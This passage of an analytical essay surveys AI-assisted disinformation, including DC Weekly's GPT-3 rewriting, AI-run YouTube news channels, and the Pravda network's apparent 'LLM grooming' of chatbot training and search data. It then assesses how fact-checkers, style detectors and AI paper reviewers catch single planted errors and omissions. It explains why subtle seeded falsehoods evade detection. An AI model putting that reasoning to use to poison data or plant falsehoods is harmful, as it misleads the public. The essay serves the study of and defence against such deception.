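The closest modern counterpart to Delmer's radio stations may be a website called DC Weekly. It posed as an American news outlet, with fictional journalists and a professional template, and filled its pages with articles taken from real outlets. It mixed in more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of the US Congress repeated its false claim that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) links the site to Russia and connects the sites that succeeded it with an operation known as CopyCop, which EEAS treats as another name for Storm-1516.

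The researchers collected 22,889 articles that DC Weekly published between April and November 2023. About a dozen invented stories among that many would be well under one in a thousand, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same months. The operators chose and rewrote the other stories to suit a partisan outlook, so those were not quite honest reporting either.

Until September 2023 the site copied its articles from elsewhere. Then its operators began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them. The researchers could date the change because the model's notes sometimes slipped into the published text. One note described the article's tone as cynical about the US government and NATO. Others contained importance scores for news stories, so the operators probably also used AI to decide which stories to take.

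After adopting AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. It had slowed down in the two months before, so Wack and colleagues compared the new rate with the busier period before that. The articles also covered a wider range of topics, perhaps because the model could give a partisan slant to stories from mainstream outlets and translate stories from Russian ones. The researchers can't rule out that something else changed at the site at the same time.

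To see whether quality had suffered, they showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, chosen at random from ten the site had published before the change and ten it had published afterwards. Reading articles from either set made people agree more with the main points than they did without reading them. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers of both sets found the site equally credible.

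So AI gave the operators more text of about the same quality. But the survey tested slanted articles about the war, not the yacht story, and each participant judged the site from an article rather than from weeks of reading. Nobody has measured whether the thousands of borrowed articles made the invented ones more believable. The borrowed articles may have helped mainly by reassuring readers who followed a link to the yacht story, glanced at the rest of the site and saw what looked like a newspaper.

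DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes the same mixture at a much larger scale. The researchers identified 26 channels in English and Russian that used AI for scripts, voices and newsreaders. The channels mostly reported real events, such as peace negotiations and unrest in Iran, but occasionally inserted one that had not happened. One video announced that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the Ukrainian port of Mykolaiv. The false reports had the same tone and production as the true ones, and DFRLab argues that accurate coverage lent them credibility.

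That argument is plausible, but DFRLab did not test it on viewers. Some of the 1.8 billion total views may also belong to older videos on other subjects, since one channel accounts for more than a billion of them and some channels existed years before the network became active in 2025. It isn't clear that the operators wanted viewers to believe anything in particular. They changed subjects together, apparently in search of whatever drew the most viewers, and YouTube ran advertisements on their videos, so an invented disaster could be profitable even if viewers soon forgot it.

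### Pages that chatbots read

The Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, is a Russian-aligned operation that presents itself as a collection of news sites. EEAS counted about 10,000 articles a day in 2025 across 101 websites, including editions for the Basque Country and the Serb part of Bosnia. EEAS suspects that these articles are partly meant for machines. The network fills the web with low-quality text in many languages, possibly to influence the data that language models learn from, a practice that researchers call *LLM grooming*.

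Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, tested ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a later project by the Kremlin-linked Social Design Agency to create thousands of fake sites and copies of Wikipedia aimed at AI systems.

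It is still disputed whether the Pravda network affects chatbots' answers. An audit records the answers but doesn't trace their sources, and a chatbot could have learned the same claim from Russian state media or social media posts. The result also depends heavily on the questions. If an auditor asks about an obscure invented story, the network's own pages may be almost the only ones that mention it, so a chatbot that searches the web will find little else. If this explains the audit results, the network's effect would be limited to questions that few people ask.

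The two explanations have different implications for a volume strategy. If nobody else has written about a subject, a few clear pages might work as well as 10,000 a day, but volume might begin to matter when the network has to compete with plenty of good reporting. In both cases, the pages have to state a claim that a chatbot can repeat, so gibberish is still at a disadvantage. Crude text does face one fewer obstacle with chatbots than with people, who may get bored and stop reading.

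### Whether anyone wants more of it

In their 2023 essay *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that fears about AI and false information were overblown. They doubted that either more false content or better false content would make much difference.

On quantity, they argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Plenty already exists, mostly for free, and the average internet user sees very little of it. Most of it is consumed by a small group of active people, who differ from others in their low trust in institutions or strong partisanship, not in their access. Conspiracy theories are available everywhere, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries. Because people have limited attention, extra misinformation mostly goes unread.

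On quality, they argue that deceivers could have made their material more convincing long ago, with Photoshop for instance, and perhaps didn't because polish conflicts with other goals, such as seeming authentic. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the improved falsehoods. AI could also help honest journalists. They estimate that, because misleading content is so rare, its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to tip the balance.

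Several of the findings above support them. Flagged falsehoods received 0.3% of the views of vaccine content on Facebook. DC Weekly's articles did not become more persuasive with AI. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* reports that overall engagement with antivaccine content did not fall when Facebook removed such content, which is what one would expect if users who wanted it found more. The essay's doubts about personal targeting have also held up reasonably well, since tailoring arguments to the listener added very little in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Simon and Altay later made the same case about voting in *Generative AI and elections*.

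The vaccine study also provides the best reply. People may have little interest in fake news sites, but they read newspapers, and misleading material there received hundreds of millions of views. A deceiver who gets one story into the mainstream no longer depends on demand for misinformation. Storm-1516 seems to aim for this when it hires influencers or stages a story that a politician might repeat, as happened with the yachts. A few famous successes among 190 stories don't suggest that this works often.

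The demand argument also treats misinformation as content that people choose. That fits a site full of conspiracy theories, but not a seeded falsehood. The officer at the heritage fund wants the correct opening date and finds a leaflet that happens to be wrong. Many readers of the Wikipedia hoaxes were in the same position, having arrived from a search engine or another Wikipedia article. They wanted information about bridges or popcorn, for which there is plenty of demand.

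Another reply concerns what AI has changed since 2023. In *Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, the propaganda researchers Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein point out that older fake accounts often gave themselves away with misused slang or copied text. AI can write convincingly in a particular community's language, and fake personas may become able to respond to people. Simon, Altay and Mercier had set aside as entirely speculative the idea of chatbots that form relationships with people and then mislead them. The conversation experiments have since shown that models can change people's opinions by talking to them, at least for a while. They have not shown that strangers would choose to have such conversations, so the sceptics' main point, that reaching people is harder than writing for them, still stands.

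The evidence from the YouTube channels is less clear. Their viewers presumably wanted news about the war and got some invented news with it because YouTube recommended it. This suggests that false news can find an audience even when people aren't specially looking for it. On the other hand, the smallest of the 26 channels had thirteen subscribers, despite using much the same methods as the largest.

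Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media. In places with few reliable outlets, a false story has less to compete with.

### What the counts leave out

Almost every figure for a real campaign counts views, shares, followers or comments, and none of these measures belief. A view may come from someone scrolling past, and people also share absurd stories to laugh at them. The Facebook study avoided this problem only because the researchers ran separate experiments to measure persuasion.

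Deceivers can also fake engagement counts. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes a false video smearing a woman, followed by hundreds of comments in English and Urdu that appeared to be AI-generated. In another operation, Chinese operatives used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game, and then to write an article claiming that the game had faced a widespread backlash. An outsider who measured the public's reaction would partly be measuring the campaign itself. Engagement counts can also understate a campaign's effect, because someone can believe a story without clicking on anything.

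The other bias affects which deceptions enter the record. Suppose there are 100 crude campaigns and 100 subtle ones, and investigators uncover 80 of the crude ones and 10 of the subtle ones. Their files would be 89% crude. Anyone who studied the files would conclude that deceivers prefer crude methods, and might also conclude that those methods don't work very well, since most of the crude campaigns attracted no one.

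Kumar and colleagues distinguish hoax articles, whose whole subject is invented, from hoax facts, which are false statements about real things, such as the false claim that the journalist John Seigenthaler had been suspected of involvement in the Kennedy assassinations. They studied only hoax articles, because Wikipedia has no way to label a single false sentence in a mostly correct article. The best data on how long falsehoods survive in an encyclopedia therefore exclude planted errors like the wrong opening date of Ostrey Bridge.

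Investigators of state campaigns have similar blind spots. They often identify an operation by its carelessness, such as identical videos on different channels, accounts that post in unison or a chatbot's notes left in an article. The researchers could date DC Weekly's switch to AI because its operators didn't read what they published. Of the content EEAS recorded, 88% was on X, and EEAS says easier access to X's data is one reason. It warns that its cases do not represent all such activity, and it could not attribute 65% of the incidents it found.

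This bias makes it risky to infer from the record that subtle deception is rare. Inferring that it is common and successful is just as risky, because an undiscovered falsehood may also have gone unread. Investigators could learn more by looking for errors in accurate-looking texts instead of waiting for operators to slip up, but that takes people and money, and the United States now devotes less of both to such work. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the FBI, the State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA have each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence operations.

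## Tests of detection and correction

Investigators mostly catch careless deceivers, so researchers can't use records of real campaigns to measure how well a detection method would work on careful deceivers. Instead, they test methods on texts whose errors they already know, usually because they planted the errors themselves.

A language-quality filter checks whether a text is coherent and well formed, a style detector estimates who or what wrote it, and a claim checker compares the text's statements with evidence. The table shows the result expected from each method on the descriptions of Ostrey Bridge. The last column covers the misleading version, which gives 1898 as the year masons began cutting stone and leaves out the opening date.

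| Method | Text about Tuesdays | Glass bridge | Wrong opening date | True but misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-quality filter | Flags it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Style detector | At best identifies the writer | At best identifies the writer | At best identifies the writer | At best identifies the writer |
| Claim checker | Finds no claim to check | Flags it | Flags it if the evidence turns up | Misses it |

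### Detectors that judge the writing

Software can measure some signs of poor writing. Laroca, Rocio and Cunha (2026), in *Measuring the (lack of) quality of disinformation*, compared news from reliable and unreliable sources. The reliable sources had more cohesive text, a different range of vocabulary and fewer structural errors, but readability differed little between the two groups. The researchers conclude that such measures can't detect disinformation on their own, particularly now that AI produces well-formed text. The measures would give a leaflet with one wrong date the same score as the corrected version.

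Style is a poor guide to truth for a different reason. People write differently when they are trying to deceive, so software can sometimes detect a lie from its wording. But in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that language models write in much the same style whether their users are honest or malicious. They studied models that complete a writer's text and models that help edit it. A detector might correctly conclude that a model had helped write the Ostrey leaflet, but that would also be true if an honest council officer had used one to tidy her grammar.

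Even authorship is getting harder to determine. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites a test in which detectors often classed human-written reviews as AI-written when a model had only polished the wording. At a large conference, even a low rate of such mistakes would produce hundreds of wrongful accusations.

Rewriting can also hide a falsehood from human readers. In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, Chen and Shu (2023) asked ten people to judge news items from the text alone. The judges recognised 41% of the false items that people had written, but only 24% of those that ChatGPT had rewritten in a serious, calm and informative style. When the researchers asked ChatGPT only for a piece of news, it invented names, dates and figures, and the judges recognised under 10% of these stories. They recognised 34% of the items in which ChatGPT had turned accurate passages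 into misleading ones. These items are the closest the tests come to a seeded falsehood, but ten judges are too few to conclude much from the difference between 34% and 41%.

Newer work finds that style does give away some texts, mainly the most overtly persuasive. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, had four models produce about 65,000 persuasive texts in six languages, then had models try to tell persuasive texts from neutral ones. They measured success with the F1 score, which falls when a detector misses persuasive texts or flags neutral ones. On the English texts, scores were about 10% higher for texts that models had written freely than for human originals, and about 20% lower for texts that models had been told to make more subtly persuasive.

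*PCoT* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2025) tests a related method, in which a model lists the persuasion techniques in a text, such as attacks on someone's reputation, before deciding whether the text is disinformation. Across five models and five collections of articles and posts, this improved detection by 15% on average over competing methods. It should work well on an angry article about the council, but the Ostrey leaflet attacks nobody and urges nothing, so the model would have no persuasion techniques to list.

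If the true and false answers in a test of truthfulness happen to differ in length or wording, a detector could do well just by learning what false answers usually look like. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes rules for rewriting both kinds of answer so that length and wording no longer reveal which are false.

### Checking a text claim by claim

*The Psychology of Falsehood* (Nandi, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the four steps that automated fact-checking normally has. The software picks out claims worth checking, retrieves evidence, compares the claims with it, and writes a justification. At some point it also has to split a long text into separate claims, and a wrong date can slip through at any of these stages.

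Fact-checking software that splits a text into separate claims can't check "It opened in 1898" until it works out what "It" refers to. *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for fact-checking, reports mixed evidence on whether splitting helps, because it can improve accuracy but also adds noise that makes the later steps harder. The review found no formal guarantee in the literature that splitting a claim into smaller ones preserves its truth.

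The way checkers choose claims helps a careful deceiver. Nandi and colleagues say that checkers should concentrate on claims that are significant, verifiable and potentially harmful. That is a sensible way to use limited effort, but it gives low priority to the opening date of a small-town bridge, because the software has no information about the grant that depends on it.

If it does select the date, it still needs evidence from outside the leaflet. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in recent research papers, half of them from astrophysics and half from machine learning, and ran twelve AI reviewing systems on them. Some errors misreported what another paper had found. In astrophysics, the researchers' own system, which always retrieves and reads the cited papers, caught 47% of these, and no other system caught more than 27%. In machine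 learning this advantage disappeared, apparently because the models had already learned the literature, and several of them caught nearly 60% of such errors.

No model is likely to know the history of Ostrey Bridge, so a checker would have to search for it. If the only pages that mention the opening date are the leaflet and copies of it, the evidence it finds will support the error. Chatbots may repeat the Pravda network's stories for the same reason.

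Checking a claim against a record can be very reliable when the record is good and the claim is numerical. *SoK* describes a system called VeriFin, which checks financial claims against official company filings using a program for logical and arithmetical reasoning. It accepted none of 600 false claims, while competing systems accepted between 6 and 92. A register of bridge openings would make the Ostrey date just as easy to check.

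The justification is useful mainly because it lets a person verify the system's verdict. The officer can confirm a flag in seconds if it comes with a quotation from the town's records, but not if it only marks the date as doubtful. An overall score would help her least, because a leaflet with 39 true claims and one false one is 97.5% accurate, and a system that averaged its verdicts would recommend it.

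### One false claim among forty

Suppose a checker catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. On the 40-claim leaflet with one wrong date, it raises an average of 0.9 correct flags and 39 × 0.05 = 1.95 wrong ones, for a total of 2.85, so about a third of its flags are right. It has an 86% chance of wrongly flagging at least one true claim. It would still raise two flags on average if the leaflet had no errors, so the officer can learn very little from the number of flags.

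The same checker would do very well on a cruder leaflet. If 20 of the 40 claims were false, it would flag 19, 18 of them correctly. Its warnings are less trustworthy when a leaflet contains only one falsehood, because most of the claims it examines are true and some of those will always look wrong. This supports the propagandists' rule regardless of what readers believe.

Several changes would help the officer. The table gives invented figures for each:

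| What she changes | Average number of flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.85 | 32% |
| Uses a checker that wrongly flags only 1% of true claims | 1.29 | 70% |
| Has each flag checked again, which keeps 90% of the right ones and drops 80% of the wrong ones | 1.20 | 68% |
| Checks only the three claims that the grant depends on, including the date | 1.00 | 90% |

Checking the key claims first works best here. It needs no better software, but it must be done by someone who knows what the decision depends on, as the officer does. A general-purpose checker lacks this information. If the false claim isn't among the three, she will miss it, but then it won't affect the grant. Someone reading the leaflet out of general interest has no such list and would have to rely on the other remedies.

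The second check is less reliable than the table suggests if it repeats the mistakes of the first. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used the same model, GPT-5, for both passes over published AI papers. The first pass flagged objective mistakes, and the second removed flags that seemed to be false alarms. The researchers then examined 316 of the remaining flags themselves and judged 263 (83%) to be correct. But these papers contained several mistakes each, and the researchers had picked ones where the software had flagged something serious. In a text with one error, the same checker's flags would probably be correct much less often.

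Making a checker stricter doesn't solve the problem. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested a dozen sets of instructions for finding errors on 1,000 graded solutions to competition problems. The strictest, such as "Extreme Skeptic", missed few errors but rejected more sound proofs, while the lenient ones did the opposite. When the instructions were combined, one open model had a 14% rate of each kind of mistake. Checking a proof is different from checking a date, but at those rates a checker would raise about six flags on the leaflet, and only about one of them would be right.

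Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, offered an AI reviewing tool to the public and collected votes on its comments. Likes outnumbered dislikes by 407 to 283, and the most common reason for a dislike was a false alarm, meaning the tool had objected to something that wasn't wrong. Only 2.5% of comments received a vote, so the overall share of false alarms is unknown. Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms more directly, on copies of papers with no planted errors. Most systems had rates below 10%, and objections to the mathematics were the main source.

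### Errors planted in scientific papers

Researchers often test AI checkers on scientific papers because the papers are long and detailed, and because a tester who changes one detail knows exactly what is wrong. In an early test, described in *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), models found the planted error in 7 of 13 computer science papers. Later tests are much larger. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had models plant errors that undermine a paper's main claims. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses real errors that had led authors to correct or withdraw their papers.

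| Test | Errors | Share found by the best system |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 real errors in 83 papers | 21% |
| Xi and colleagues | 713, one per paper | 39% with ten guesses, 19% with three |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 in five papers | 60% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Several kinds, in papers from eight fields | 72% |
| Litvak | 100 in ten papers | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357 in 30 papers | 71% in astrophysics, 81% in machine learning |

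The table lists the tests from oldest to newest. Models improved a great deal over that time, but the tests also differ in difficulty. Xi and colleagues used errors written by models and discarded any that the same model could later find. Only 7% of the errors that GPT-5 wrote passed all their filters, so low scores were almost guaranteed. Many of the errors that Son and colleagues collected were duplicated images. OpenAI's o3, the best model in their test, found none of those, but within four attempts it found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs.

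*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that a single request to a model now catches more than half of 29 equation and proof errors from the same collection, and compares this with the original best score of 21%. That score included the duplicated images, so the comparison overstates the improvement.

Models do well when an error contradicts something else in the text. Zubeldia and colleagues changed numbers so that a paper's abstract disagreed with its main text, or so that percentages added up to more than 100%. The best systems caught 91% of these numerical errors, in one case by writing and running short programs to redo the sums. Almost every system caught more blatant errors than subtle ones.

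These tests include few errors like the wrong date on Ostrey Bridge, which contradicts nothing else in the leaflet. Nguyen and colleagues removed any planted error that could pass for a typing mistake, such as a changed value that nothing later in the paper relied on. Even with those removed, the best system caught only 47% of small changes to formulas and numbers, compared with 83% of false claims and 85% of errors in experimental design. A single wrong fact would presumably be even harder to catch, unless the model happened to know the right one. One of the papers that Bianchi and colleagues checked gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. GPT-5 caught this without searching the web, so it must have remembered the figure.

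The simplified model of the BMJ's reviewers predicted that a text with one error would survive better than a text with many, but none of these tests varied the number of errors.

Different systems miss different errors, so defenders can catch more by combining them. Litvak's best system found 71 errors, but all the systems together found 93. Nguyen and colleagues got from 72% to 83% by combining six models. Combining systems also adds up their false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. His best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 for each. Many of the comments that matched no planted error may have pointed to real faults, but somebody would have to read them all to find out.

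Software now seems to compare well with hurried human readers at finding errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that after an artificial intelligence conference tried AI reviews alongside human ones, participants credited the AI reviews with catching technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed.

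### When every sentence is true

Litvak's first set of planted errors was too easy, and the models found nearly all of them. To make the test harder, he removed a sentence from one paper explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. From another, he removed the researchers' statement that they had reported every measure and exclusion, which leaves open the possibility that they ran many analyses and published only the flattering ones. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions like these.

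Litvak points to another test, AbsenceBench, in which models did badly at identifying what was missing from a document even when they had both the original and the edited copy, whereas the officer would have only the edited copy.

Newer models may still have this problem. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes an experiment on 21 papers with two GPT-6 models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers deleted the papers' statements of limitations and negative results, and compared the effect with deleting the same amount of background text. The papers' percentile ranks changed by only 1.1 points on average with the GPT models and 1.4 points with Claude, and neither change was clearly different from zero. The AI reviewers neither rewarded the omissions nor penalised them much. They were rating papers rather than looking for gaps, so the experiment doesn't show what they would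 have found if asked to look.

Claim checkers have a more basic difficulty with selective facts. Nandi and colleagues cite a headline saying that a doctor had died after his second vaccine dose, which was true but left out the cause of death and his medical history. The headline closely resembles the *Chicago Tribune* one that Facebook users saw so often. A checker that breaks it into parts can confirm the doctor, the death and the vaccination.

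*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that stricter logic won't help detect claims that are true but misleading. For example, a sentence might lead readers to think that a fight caused John and Marilyn to break up, when John had already decided to leave. The sentence is literally compatible with the facts, so a system that tests only whether a conclusion follows from true premises will pass it, even though readers infer something false. *SoK* accepts this argument and treats such claims as a limit on formal methods.

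Software can do better if someone supplies the missing context. Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Beware of deception*, trained a model to sort political claims into true, false and half-true, which they defined as partly true but missing a crucial detail. Their model didn't have to find any evidence, because it received sentences from the explanations that professional fact-checkers had already written. It correctly labelled 408 of 481 half-true claims, or 85%. But it also called 96 true claims and 68 false ones half-true, so only 71% of its half-true labels were right. (The paper gives these two rates the other way round, but the number of claims of each type in its test set fits only this reading.)

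*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) takes a similar approach to news previews, the headline and picture people see before opening a story. It uses the complete story as the reference and keeps only previews that readers can't interpret properly without knowing, for example, why something happened. This works when the complete story exists, but nobody has written one for Ostrey Bridge.

The officer has a simpler defence. If the application form has a box for the opening date, the applicants must either fill it in, which gives her a claim to check, or leave it conspicuously empty. A list of required facts makes omissions visible, but only those its writer thought of.

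### Helping readers

Warnings might make readers more careful, but they may also lead readers to doubt things that are true. *Striking the balance between fake and real* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) tested this on 1,105 Americans. Some read a message on how to spot fake news, and others read a gentler one explaining that most regular news can be trusted. A control group read about the restoration of a Rembrandt painting. Everyone then judged eight true and eight false headlines. The messages had no significant overall effect on how people judged the true headlines or the false ones.

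In unplanned analyses that took people's trust in the media into account, a general warning lowered belief in the accurate headlines by 1.26 points on a scale from −8 to 8. A warning specifically about the war in Ukraine lowered belief in the false ones by about the same amount. As in the German study of Covid-19 articles, these figures apply to a reader who scores zero on the other measure, in this case trust in the media. For someone with average trust, the same model gives a drop of only about 0.2 points in each case. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that warnings damage trust in accurate news, except perhaps among people who already distrust the media.

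Other experiments have produced conflicting results. Hameleers and van der Meer cite one by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2022), in which games that teach people to recognise manipulation made them doubt false headlines but did not make them better at telling true from false. They also cite a study by Guess and colleagues (2020), in which a short message improved people's judgment in the United States and India.

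Even a small increase in readers' rejection of true items would matter, because most of what people read is true. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reader sees 1,000 news items, 10 of them false. A warning makes her reject an additional 10% of the false items and an additional 1% of the true ones. She avoids one falsehood but rejects about ten more true items, so the false-alarm problem also arises when the checker is a person.

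Conversation with an AI can correct specific beliefs, but it may not teach people to judge news without its help. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, they judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fabricated, discussed them with a chatbot that could search the web, and judged them again. Each session ended with new items that they judged alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy on the items they had discussed by 21 percentage points on average. But their accuracy on the new items fell by 15.3 points from the first session to the last.

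People recognised real news as well as before, so the whole decline came from fabricated items. The chatbot may not have caused it. Every participant used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show the effect of four weeks of similar tasks alone, and the researchers say fatigue may have played a part. Before talking to the chatbot in each session, people scored only 6.8 points lower in the last week than in the first, which could be chance. It is safer to conclude that they learned nothing lasting than that the chatbot made them worse.

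The chatbot's task was also unusually easy, because the researchers had removed in advance the six items it misjudged. Participants therefore rarely if ever saw it be confidently wrong. Still, the results suggest a better design. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes unaided, and those whose chatbot gave the answer at the start tended to be worse. These correlations came from a search through many conversational habits, so some may be due to chance.

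These studies of warnings and dialogue used items that were wholly real or wholly false, so we can infer little from the results about an accurate leaflet with one wrong date. Better evidence that correction can work on partly false material comes from the students who marked errors in a story and the people whom GPT-4o corrected after it had argued for a conspiracy theory. Both methods identified the particular statements that were wrong. Fact-checks of the partly false German articles also did this, but hardly changed readers' opinions.

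In *lateral reading*, the reader leaves a page to find out what other sources say about the site or organisation behind it, instead of studying the page closely. This suits sites like DC Weekly, whose borrowed articles and professional design would reassure anyone who stayed on the page. A search would show that its journalists are fictional. Lateral reading should also save effort, since one search about the source can replace checks on dozens of claims.

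This method checks only the source, though, and a seeded falsehood may appear in a source with a good reputation. Someone who looked up the outlets that Doppelganger copied would find them respectable, and might trust the copies unless she noticed the wrong web address. If the leaflet came from Ostrey's own council, the officer would find that the council was genuine and usually reliable, and she would have even less reason to question the date. To check it, she would have to look up the bridge itself.
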